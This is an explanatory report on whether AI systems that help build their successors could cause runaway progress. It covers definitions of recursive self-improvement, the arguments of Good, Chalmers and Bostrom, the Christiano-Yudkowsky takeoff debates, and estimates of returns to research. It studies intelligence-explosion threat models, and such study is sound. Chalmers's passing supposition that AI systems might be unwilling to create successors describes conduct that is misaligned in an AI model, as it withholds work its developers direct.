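# Whether AI systems that help build their own replacements would lead to runaway progress

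## What it means for an AI system to help make itself obsolete

Recursive self-improvement is the repeated process in which AI helps build better AI, which then contributes more to the AI that follows. A model writes code for the team building the next model, runs some of the team's experiments, and generates part of the next model's training data. When the next model is ready, it takes over as the *successor* because it does the same work better or more cheaply. AI companies already work this way, but it is an open question whether this only helps progress or makes it run away.

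People often mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". Some AI companies apply it to any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job unaided, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Researchers' definitions differ too. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes an AI system that designs and creates a better one, which does the same in turn. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes, and runs in its revised form from then on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loosest definitions would cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Depending on the definition, it can be right to say that recursive self-improvement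 has been going on for years or that it has not begun. This report uses the phrase for the repeated process of AI helping to build better AI, whether humans do most, some or none of the work.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developers start by collecting data: text, code and images from the internet, demonstrations by human experts, and synthetic data, which other models generate. Meanwhile, researchers run small-scale experiments with changes to the model's design or training method, and keep those that seem likely to help on a large scale. The computing power used for these experiments is called *experimental compute*, and it can make up most of a developer's research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute on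 experiments in 2024, and 10 per cent on final training runs.

The training run comes next. Thousands of chips adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts the data well. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), this can take three months or more. In post-training, developers then train the model further on instructions, on ratings of its answers, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant, and developers can repeat it several times on the same model.

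An existing AI system can help at each of these stages. It can write the training code, propose and run experiments, produce synthetic data, or grade another model's answers. *Uplift* is the factor by which such help multiplies the output of researchers or engineers. AI cannot increase the supply of chips in the short run, but it can help find ways to get more out of the existing ones. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little computing it takes to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the computing required halves. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which amounts to between nine and ten doublings of efficiency.

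### When improvement feeds back

Talk of AI making itself obsolete runs together four situations, and they do not all produce a feedback loop.

One way an AI system can help make itself obsolete is by editing itself. In the older literature, the typical self-improver was a "seed AI", a program designed to gain intelligence mainly by rewriting itself. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, usefully distinguishes repeated self-improvement, where the gains merely add up, from recursive self-improvement, where each round of edits also makes the agent better at editing and so helps the next round. The entry classes human progress as non-recursive because people still have the brains of fifty thousand years ago. That example is less convincing, since writing, mathematics and computers all made people better at discovering things, which is feedback by any ordinary standard.

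Today's AI companies mostly use one system to build a better one, rather than having a system rewrite itself. The old weights stay as they were, and a new set replaces them. The process becomes recursive when the new system helps build the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore places the recursion in the whole research arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. It also cautions that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that improvements from one cycle are raising the capacity for the next.

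A system can also become obsolete without helping to build its replacement. If a chess program loses its users to a stronger rival that it played no part in building, there is no feedback loop. Most technology becomes obsolete this way, so the fact that models replace each other quickly is not by itself evidence of recursive self-improvement.

Lastly, developers may build a system specifically to produce its replacement. That purpose alone does not make the process recursive, because the replacement must also help build the system after it. Such a system might produce one excellent successor that is used only to answer customers' questions, and the process would end there. A general coding assistant that nobody intended for building AI may still help create its own successor, simply because its makers' engineers use it every day.

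The important questions in every case are whether the earlier system's work made the later one better, and whether that improvement makes the later one more productive in the next round. Four harder cases show how much can depend on the answers.

A compiler turns the code programmers write into instructions for a chip, and many compilers compile their own next version. If programmers add a trick for producing faster code and then compile the compiler with itself, the compiler runs faster too. Repeating this step adds no further speed. The developers of GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, check that the last two rounds produce identical results, since a difference would mean a bug. The faster compiler saves its programmers some time, which helps them improve it a little sooner, but all the new ideas come from them.

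Chips are a stronger case. Better chips run better chip-design tools, as Chan and colleagues observe, and those tools help engineers design the next chips. This feedback loop has run for decades without producing runaway progress. Each new generation of chips depends on factories that take years to build, and Cunningham and colleagues count semiconductors among the industries where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

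A model can also rewrite the software around it (its prompts, memory and tools) while leaving its own weights alone. This can form a loop if the new software makes the model better at writing such software, but often it only makes the model better at some other task. In the experiments of *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot and repaired them based on their failures. In the 14 trials that needed at least one round of repair, the final programs' success rate on fresh layouts was on average 13.3 percentage points higher than the first drafts'. Final scores had almost no correlation with first-draft scores (0.10), as repair lifted weak and strong drafts alike towards a ceiling that depended mostly on the task. The finished programs stacked bowls and hung up mugs, so improving them did not make the model better at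 writing programs.

The last case is a large model that trains a smaller one, usually through distillation, in which the small model learns to reproduce the large one's answers. The small model can be a successor even if it is less capable, because it can take over work that it costs less to run on. It contributes to further AI development if the developer has thousands of copies work on research code, since the same chips then support more research than before. It does not if the developer only sells it to customers.

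### How much the system does by itself

When an AI system helps build its successor, people may do most of the work or none of it, and some researchers rank systems by how much people do. The best-known ranking is in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and others. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* covered it. It sets out five levels, which CNA describes in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. At the lowest level, a system carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the next, it chooses how to upgrade itself. In the later stages, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after its release. At the highest level, it keeps refining the methods by which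 AI improves.

Under the scheme, an improvement has to outlast the task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects a single answer doesn't qualify. Its creators expect progress to be easier in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery, and they give no timetable.

These levels rank who decides what, not how fast a system improves. A top-level system might refine its methods slowly, while a bottom-level one following a good human recipe on many chips might improve fast. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades the evidence for recursion on a scale from L0 to L3 and records human involvement separately. At L0, a system adapts within one task and then loses the change. At L1, the gain carries over to later tasks. L2 requires the system to have revised its own improvement process and to keep using the revision. L3 requires a controlled comparison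 in which the revised system learns better than the old one did. The robot programs above would count as a lasting gain in the product, but nobody showed that the model had become a better programmer, as L3 would require.

### From feedback to an intelligence explosion

Arguments about pace use another ladder, with four rungs.

| Rung | What holds there |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Some of the output of AI systems goes into making later AI systems. |
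| Full automation of AI research | AI systems can do every task in AI research and development at least as well as people, at no greater cost. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human labour and the stock of chips, stop growing. |
| Intelligence explosion | AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less. |

Each of these steps needs its own argument, because taking the first does not by itself show that the last will follow. I. J. Good, the statistician who set out the idea of runaway progress in 1965, was more confident. He wrote that once a machine could design better machines there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

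Feedback need not lead to full automation. If AI takes over the coding but cannot judge which experiments are worth running, human labour still limits progress. Full automation also refers to what AI systems are able to do, so people could still hold research jobs after it is reached. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption could keep them there.

Replacing every researcher in a laboratory with an AI system of equal skill and cost would not by itself speed up progress. Progress accelerates only if each improvement adds enough research capacity to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. The usual measure of this balance is the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the analysis that Chan and colleagues summarise, which assumes full automation,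 progress speeds up if *r* is above one and fades if it is below. Cunningham and colleagues break this feedback loop into links and give each an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in an input. One weak link, such as a shortage of experimental compute, can slow the whole loop.

The stages do not have to come in this order. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even if human labour stopped growing. A laboratory with a fixed human staff could therefore, in principle, pass this threshold while those people still did work that no machine could do.

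Progress can accelerate without amounting to an explosion. If its pace rose by a tenth every year, the pace would still take more than seven years to double. Much depends on the *generation time*, the time it takes to get from one AI system to a successor that is itself working on the next. Acceleration can also be temporary, in what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". One cause they give is that some kinds of improvement have low ceilings. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, it can improve only by a factor of two.

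Writers also disagree about what counts as the last stage, an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which means that in a model they pass every finite level before a fixed date. Mathematicians call this a *finite-time singularity*. Chan and colleagues require only that years of advances happen in months or less. If progress ran at twelve times its normal pace for two years and then stopped, 24 years of progress would have happened in two. That would be an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by Cunningham and colleagues'. This report uses the looser definition from here on because it is better for judging real events, since no system with a finite number of chips will ever have infinite capability. A related term, *takeoff*, means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and is called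 fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

### Measuring a year of progress

Claiming that years of progress happened in months requires a rough estimate of how much progress a normal year brings. Two measures are common.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so that models that took different tests can be compared on the same scale. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

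The *time horizon* is a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, often 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It may need only minutes for each, and it may fail at many shorter tasks.

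Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their calculations and warn that both measures have flaws. One limitation that bears directly on the feedback loop is that they track a model's performance on tests but not how much faster its developers build the next model by using it.

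## The argument that machines building better machines would run away

Good got from feedback to an explosion in a few lines. Written out in full, his argument needs four premises:

1. AI can do the work of designing AI.
2. A better designer produces a still better designer.
3. Each new designer can repeat the step.
4. Nothing stops the process soon.

If all four are true, AI will soon be far more capable than the people who started the process.

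### Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

Good's 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than its makers. The first premise is therefore true by definition. The definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine and how much better its designs would be than ours. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect what would happen once the machine existed.

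The philosopher David Chalmers fills in the argument's missing steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for systems of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He takes "soon" to mean within decades, and allows that AI itself may take centuries to arrive.

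The move from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, it can design a machine at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its designer could design. These gains compound, so at 10 per cent per generation, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations.

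Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each step. A *defeater* is anything that keeps an intelligent system, human or artificial, from using its capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. He keeps the definition narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevents an intelligence explosion, his conclusion would be true by definition.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* expresses the argument as a ratio. A system's rate of improvement equals the design effort going into it ("optimization power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). At first, people supply the effort. The system contributes more as it gets better, and after the *crossover* it supplies most of the effort itself.

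The outcome depends on the resistance to further improvement. If resistance is constant and the system's effort is proportional to its capability, capability grows exponentially. If resistance rises as fast as effort does, capability improves at a steady rate. If resistance falls as the system improves, capability grows faster than exponentially.

The crossover itself matters less than one might expect. Let H be a constant amount of human effort, I the system's capability, cI the effort it supplies, and R a constant resistance. Then:

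rate of improvement = (H + cI) / R

Total effort, H + cI, grows at the same percentage rate, c/R, before and after the crossover. If it doubled in the two years before, it will double again in the two years after. A burst at the crossover would need some other cause, such as a fall in resistance or a rush of new investment.

### Whether AI can do the designing

Chalmers gives two reasons to think human-level AI is possible. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. John Lucas and Roger Penrose objected that human thought goes beyond what any computer program can do, and John Searle objected that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers replies that the argument requires only intelligent behaviour, and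 doesn't require AI to be a conventional program. A machine that designs better machines has the same effect on the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

People must also be able to extend the method that produces the AI. Emulating a brain more accurately only gives a more faithful copy of the same brain. Machine learning is more promising in this respect, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

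The argument doesn't require AI to match people at everything. Chalmers shows that it works for any ability if having more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming might be such an ability. But an explosion in programming ability would spread only to abilities that correlate with it or that good programmers can build into other systems, and these may not include skill at making peace.

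It is now hard to deny that AI can do some of the designing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists examples including finding better optimisation algorithms for training in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. The current disagreement is about what happens while AI can do only part of the work.

### Whether a better designer produces a still better one

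Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis is the most promising place to attack his argument. When he replied to 26 commentaries on his paper in 2012, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, attacked this premise in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that science is already a self-improving system, because discoveries give scientists better instruments and theories, and the number of scientists has grown greatly. Yet in his view science advances at a roughly constant rate, because discoveries get harder to make and large fields are harder to coordinate. If exponentially growing inputs have produced only steady progress, adding AI systems as researchers might do little more than keep progress steady.

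This objection is serious, but Chollet's observation covers only the growing difficulty of research. Suppose the number of scientists doubles every 20 years while science advances by one step a year. Each scientist must then be half as productive after 20 steps as before. In ordinary science, the extra scientists come mostly from growing populations and budgets. In AI research, the steps themselves can supply extra labour, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Progress accelerates if 20 steps more than double the research labour, and slows down if they less than double it. The value of *r* measures the balance between this added labour and the growing difficulty.

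In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), David Thorstad also argues that explosive growth rests on implausible assumptions. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

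How damaging this is depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means roughly ten-to-one odds, so a player whose rating climbs steadily improves exponentially when measured by odds. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He requires only that it work on a measure that fits our ordinary sense of far greater intelligence. For the feedback loop, the most useful measure is how much AI research a system can do.

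Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent defender of the idea of an intelligence explosion, objects to extrapolating from the past at all. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his example of minds that run a million times as fast as ours. For them, the time from Socrates's birth to Alan Turing's death would pass in 20.9 hours. It would be strange to expect such minds to need another year and a half to design the next generation of chips just because humans did. Past rates of progress depended on who was doing the research, which is a good reason not to treat old trends as laws of nature. But it doesn't show that the new rate would keep rising, since even very fast minds would have to wait for experiments and factories.

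### Whether the step can repeat, and where it would happen

Even if one machine designs a better one, later gains may shrink or stop. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Improvement could also stop at a local peak, where every small change makes the system worse.

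Chalmers thinks these limits are unlikely to take effect soon. It would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence, and a designer that can't improve a design through small changes can switch to a quite different one. His argument also requires only enough rounds to get far beyond human ability, not an endless series.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, raised a different objection in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that a single project could build an AI that improved itself far beyond everyone else's within hours or, at most, a few years. Hanson expected progress more like the Industrial Revolution, with many people contributing inventions over decades and building on one another's work. He doubted that one small team could outgrow the rest of the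 world, because innovators usually depend on others' ideas, and others buy or copy theirs.

Yudkowsky replied that some advances are too different from ordinary inventions to spread like that. He later pointed to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which he credited to the company's unusual ability to combine many ideas into one working system. Some kinds of gains also spread more easily than others. A departing employee can take a new training method with them, but changes that a system makes to its own peculiar internal workings may be useless to a rival.

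Hanson's objection works better as an argument about who benefits than as an argument against acceleration. If every company copies every improvement, the feedback loop can still run across the whole industry. Copying also takes time, and if a leader's research runs ten times faster than before, a rival three months behind trails by what would have been 30 months of research at the old pace.

### Whether anything would stop it soon

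Most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of something they need. An AI research effort could run short of computing power or useful data, for example. Chalmers expects energy to last for many generations of AI+, and he thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational. People might decide not to build more capable systems, or the systems might be unwilling to create their successors.

The word "soon" in the last premise is important. Ord notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve that later levels off, and he expects something similar where models show AI capability growing without limit. But a limit at a million times today's capability would still allow the thousandfold increase that some people worry about. To block the conclusion, a critic has to show that the limit is close.

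### The help that weaker systems give first

All these versions of the argument focus on a machine that already matches or exceeds its designers. Real AI systems began helping to build their successors long before reaching that level, and much of the disagreement about takeoff is over what difference this makes.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds a system that is very good at AI research, someone will build one that is slightly worse. That system will still be very useful, so research will already be moving faster when the better one arrives. The same is true of each earlier system. Investors have a reason to fund these intermediate systems, since a somewhat weaker one could make them a great deal of money six months sooner. Christiano therefore predicted that the world economy, which now takes about 25 years to double, will double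 within four years before it first doubles within one. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In a later conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed what this would mean for AI research. Christiano imagined AI making the whole field, people included, move twice as fast. The next doubling of the pace might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year, so the gradual start he expected could lead to a very steep finish. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about what would come before the steep part. In another exchange, they debated how fast AI would be improving itself when it took over from human researchers. Christiano said it would be improving at whatever pace the humans had reached by then.

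Yudkowsky replied that small differences can matter enormously in a feedback loop. He compared AI to a nuclear pile, in which neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, the reaction dies away, but if they lead to 1,001, it grows. After 10,000 generations, the first pile has less than a ten-thousandth of the neutrons it started with, and the second has about 22,000 times as many. Likewise, a system that is mediocre at improving AI might stall, while a slightly better one improves faster and faster.

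Growth just above the threshold is slow, which weakens the comparison with a nuclear pile. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, their number takes 693 generations to double. That happens quickly in a pile because neutron generations are so short. If a generation of AI took three months, the same doubling would take 173 years. For an abrupt takeoff, the system must either go well past the threshold or get through its generations very quickly. Either could happen, but the existence of a threshold doesn't imply either.

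Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost none of our technology. Christiano answered that natural selection wasn't favouring chimpanzees that were good at technology, so small changes could later make a huge difference. But AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and will take any easy improvement they can find. Astral Codex Ten likens the chimpanzee to a company with brilliant products and no sales department. Sales shoot up when it hires one, but most companies already have one. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still produced a small change with very wide effects, so such changes must exist. That shows a leap is possible, but not that AI developers are likely to make one after years of looking for smaller gains.

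Astral Codex Ten also asks whether an AI could do two-thirds of groundbreaking AI research but not the rest. Yudkowsky's view seems to require that AI either skip this stage or pass through it in hours or days. But many laboratories have interns who do much of the work and still need a professor for the hardest problems, so it would be odd if AI never went through a similar stage.

Yudkowsky has a stronger case when he doubts that the world economy would show the acceleration in advance. Regulators can keep a self-driving car off the road for years after it works, but a developer can use a coding model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal while economic growth hardly changed.

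Christiano predicted that coding tools would improve gradually, and they have. But this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he also thought progress could be smooth until shortly before a sudden change.

### Gradual progress can be fast

Progress could become fast even if AI takes over AI research gradually. In Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, Ajeya Cotra described a feedback loop that starts with researchers handing small tasks to models such as GPT-4, then giving each new model more of the work. By the time AI can do all of the research, the field may already be moving much faster than before. Cotra concluded that people should expect major milestones to arrive sooner and pass more quickly than if humans did everything.

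Tom Davidson, then Cotra's colleague, modelled this process in detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the progress he forecast as continuous but fast. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

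Steady automation can end in a steep rise in research speed. Suppose a research project needs 100 days of work, and AI can do 80 days' worth of it ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the whole project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. The table gives the overall speed for other shares of the work.

| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed if AI is 100 times faster |
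|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times |

The last few per cent of automation matter so much because human work takes up most of the remaining time. If AI works ten times faster than people, automating the first 10 per cent of a project speeds it up by only a tenth, while automating the last 10 per cent nearly doubles its speed.

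This also helps with a narrower dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expected that by the time people leave a process altogether, they will be adding only a little to it, so their departure won't cause a jump. He is roughly right if AI is ten times faster than people, because going from 95 to 100 per cent automation then makes research about 1.45 times faster. If AI is 100 times faster, the same change makes research six times faster. A large jump is therefore possible if AI becomes extremely fast at most research while the rest still depends on slower human work.

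The calculation assumes the project always needs the same mix of tasks, done one after another. Researchers could do better by choosing projects that rely more on what AI does well, or worse if they have to spend time checking its work. Doing research ten times faster also wouldn't produce ten times as much progress if new ideas are getting harder to find.

Feedback makes the rise steeper still. Suppose full automation requires ten years of research at the human pace, each year's worth of research automates another tenth of the work, and AI does the automated work ten times faster than people. If developers use AI as soon as it can help, they finish in five and a half years instead of ten. The first tenth of the research takes over 11 months and the last tenth takes less than two.

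### What early help does to the later jump

In this example, early help brings full automation forward by four and a half years. Starting the acceleration sooner doesn't make the automated researchers any less capable, and it leaves people less time to prepare for them.

Early help from AI can also make the later jump smaller by using up easy improvements, but only if it leads developers to find more of them by the time research is fully automated than they otherwise would have. If full automation requires a certain set of discoveries, the same ideas remain afterward whether people found that set in ten years or people and AI found it in five and a half. Developers could find more than that set if AI gets good at one narrow kind of improvement, such as speeding up low-level code, and nearly exhausts it before it can do the rest of the research. They could also use up more ideas because full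 automation comes earlier, when there are fewer chips, and so requires better algorithms.

Early help from AI also means that research is already faster when full automation arrives. If AI were no use until it could do everything, research in the example would go from its normal pace to ten times that pace overnight. If AI were already doing 95 per cent of the work, full automation would only raise the pace from 6.9 times normal to ten times. Christiano could therefore say that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI has a larger effect on the world before it becomes superintelligent.

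Yudkowsky objected that this comparison treats the arrival of superintelligence as a fixed date. In his view, a sudden takeoff could come before gradual progress had got very far. If the two kinds of takeoff would begin at different times, no one can infer from a smaller final jump how long they have before it.

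## When each generation speeds up the next enough to keep accelerating

Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on *r*, which compares the research labour that each improvement adds with how much harder the next one is to find. Most of the recent estimates of *r* start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology.

### Jones's equation

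Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. In the form used by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, Jones's equation is:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ / A^β

The growth rate is the proportion by which A rises each year, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among many people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate some of one another's work, which puts λ below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, the growth rate a given team can achieve halves each time efficiency quadruples.

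A team of fixed size therefore makes slower and slower percentage gains, so the team has to grow to keep A's growth rate steady. Doubling the team multiplies L^λ by 2^λ, and A can then double λ/β times before its growth rate falls back to where it started. This ratio equals *r*, even though *r* was defined by cumulative effort, because the cumulative effort of a steadily growing team doubles as often as its size does.

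### Replacing the researchers

Now suppose that AI can do all of the research. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so the amount of AI labour is the computing power available for research, C, multiplied by efficiency: L = C × A. Ord puts this into Jones's equation, which then becomes:

growth rate of A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency now doubles the AI workforce. The larger workforce multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty divides it by 2^β. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with every doubling, even without more chips or people. If λ equals β, growth stays exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Since *r* is λ/β, the threshold for acceleration is *r* = 1.

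The number of chips, C, does not affect the threshold. A developer with ten times as many chips makes faster progress at first, but that progress still fades if *r* is below 1.

Here *r* means λ/β, while Ord uses *r* for 1 + λ − β. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere their values generally differ. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, λ/β is 2 and Ord's quantity is 1.25.

The step most open to doubt is L = C × A. If researchers learn to run the same model on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so the equation holds. If they instead learn to train a better model with the same computing power, they get more capable AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable to treat this as a proportional increase in labour. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, and if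 so, the equation understates the benefit of better models. For a similar reason, Ord says the equation describes an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would help more.

### What the threshold means in practice

Suppose efficiency takes six months to double the first time. If λ is 1, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

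| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 6 months | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 6 months | 2.4 months | about 3 weeks | 26 months |

Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. All three cases start at the same speed, so someone watching the first doubling could not tell them apart.

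When *r* is 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into about 29 months. The end of that period is the model's finite-time singularity, and the equation must stop describing real research by then. But most of the acceleration could still happen before efficiency reached a limit. If *r* stayed at 1.5 until efficiency had risen a millionfold, and progress then stopped, that would be about nine days before the singularity. Efficiency would by then be doubling 100 times as fast as at the start.

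The steepness of the acceleration depends on λ − β as well as *r*. If *r* is still 1.5 but λ is 0.5, each doubling is only 11 per cent shorter than the last, and the singularity comes after 55 months instead of 29. The acceleration also depends on the form of the equation. Ord shows that if the growth rate of A rises in proportion to the logarithm of A, progress is faster than any exponential but does not become infinite at any finite date.

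### Estimates of *r* from human research

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so all estimates of *r* come from research done mainly by people. The longest record covers the whole US economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by an average of 1.41 per cent a year while research input grew by 5.15 per cent, which gives an *r* of about 0.27. Erdil and colleagues report estimates between 0.25 and 0.32 from other methods.

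They also found that the American data did little to separate λ from β. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 67 years of figures were worth only about three independent observations for this purpose. The data could not even rule out a λ of zero, at which adding researchers has no effect.

Erdil and colleagues had a better test in Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers publicly record its playing strength and the tests they run on proposed changes. They worked out how much less computing the program needed over time to play equally well, and used the number of tests per day as the research input. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which makes *r* about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is below the threshold of 1, but not by enough to rule out 1. The number of tests per day is also closer to a measure of experimental compute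 than of labour.

Estimates for AI itself are higher. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied Jones's equation to computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards). They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research labour. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

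These figures are very uncertain. For language models, the 90 per cent credible interval is 1.07 to 3.21, meaning that the true value has a 90 per cent chance of falling in that range if the statistical model is right. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would fade.

These intervals don't cover errors in the data. A count of papers on language leaves out useful ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which came largely from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader measure of research would have grown more slowly, which would make the true *r* higher. They also had only an average growth rate for software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

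Chan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction. Training compute grew very fast in the years that the estimates cover, and some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Gains that depended on more chips may therefore look like gains from research alone, so *r* would be lower if the supply of chips were fixed. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise *r*.

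To avoid counting papers, Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency across the field roughly tripled each year. If computing makes up two-thirds of the research input and staff the rest, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. That puts *r* at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

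The OpenAI figures also show that automating the staff would leave a large part of the research input unchanged. With the chips fixed, doubling the AI labour would raise the total input by only 26 per cent under a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula for combining labour and chips. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of *r* by three to judge whether software progress could accelerate without more chips. The highest estimate falls from 1.9 to about 0.63, so all of them are below 1.

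In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. The same chips could then support more and more experiments. This helps only if useful experiments don't have to grow along with the models researchers want to build.

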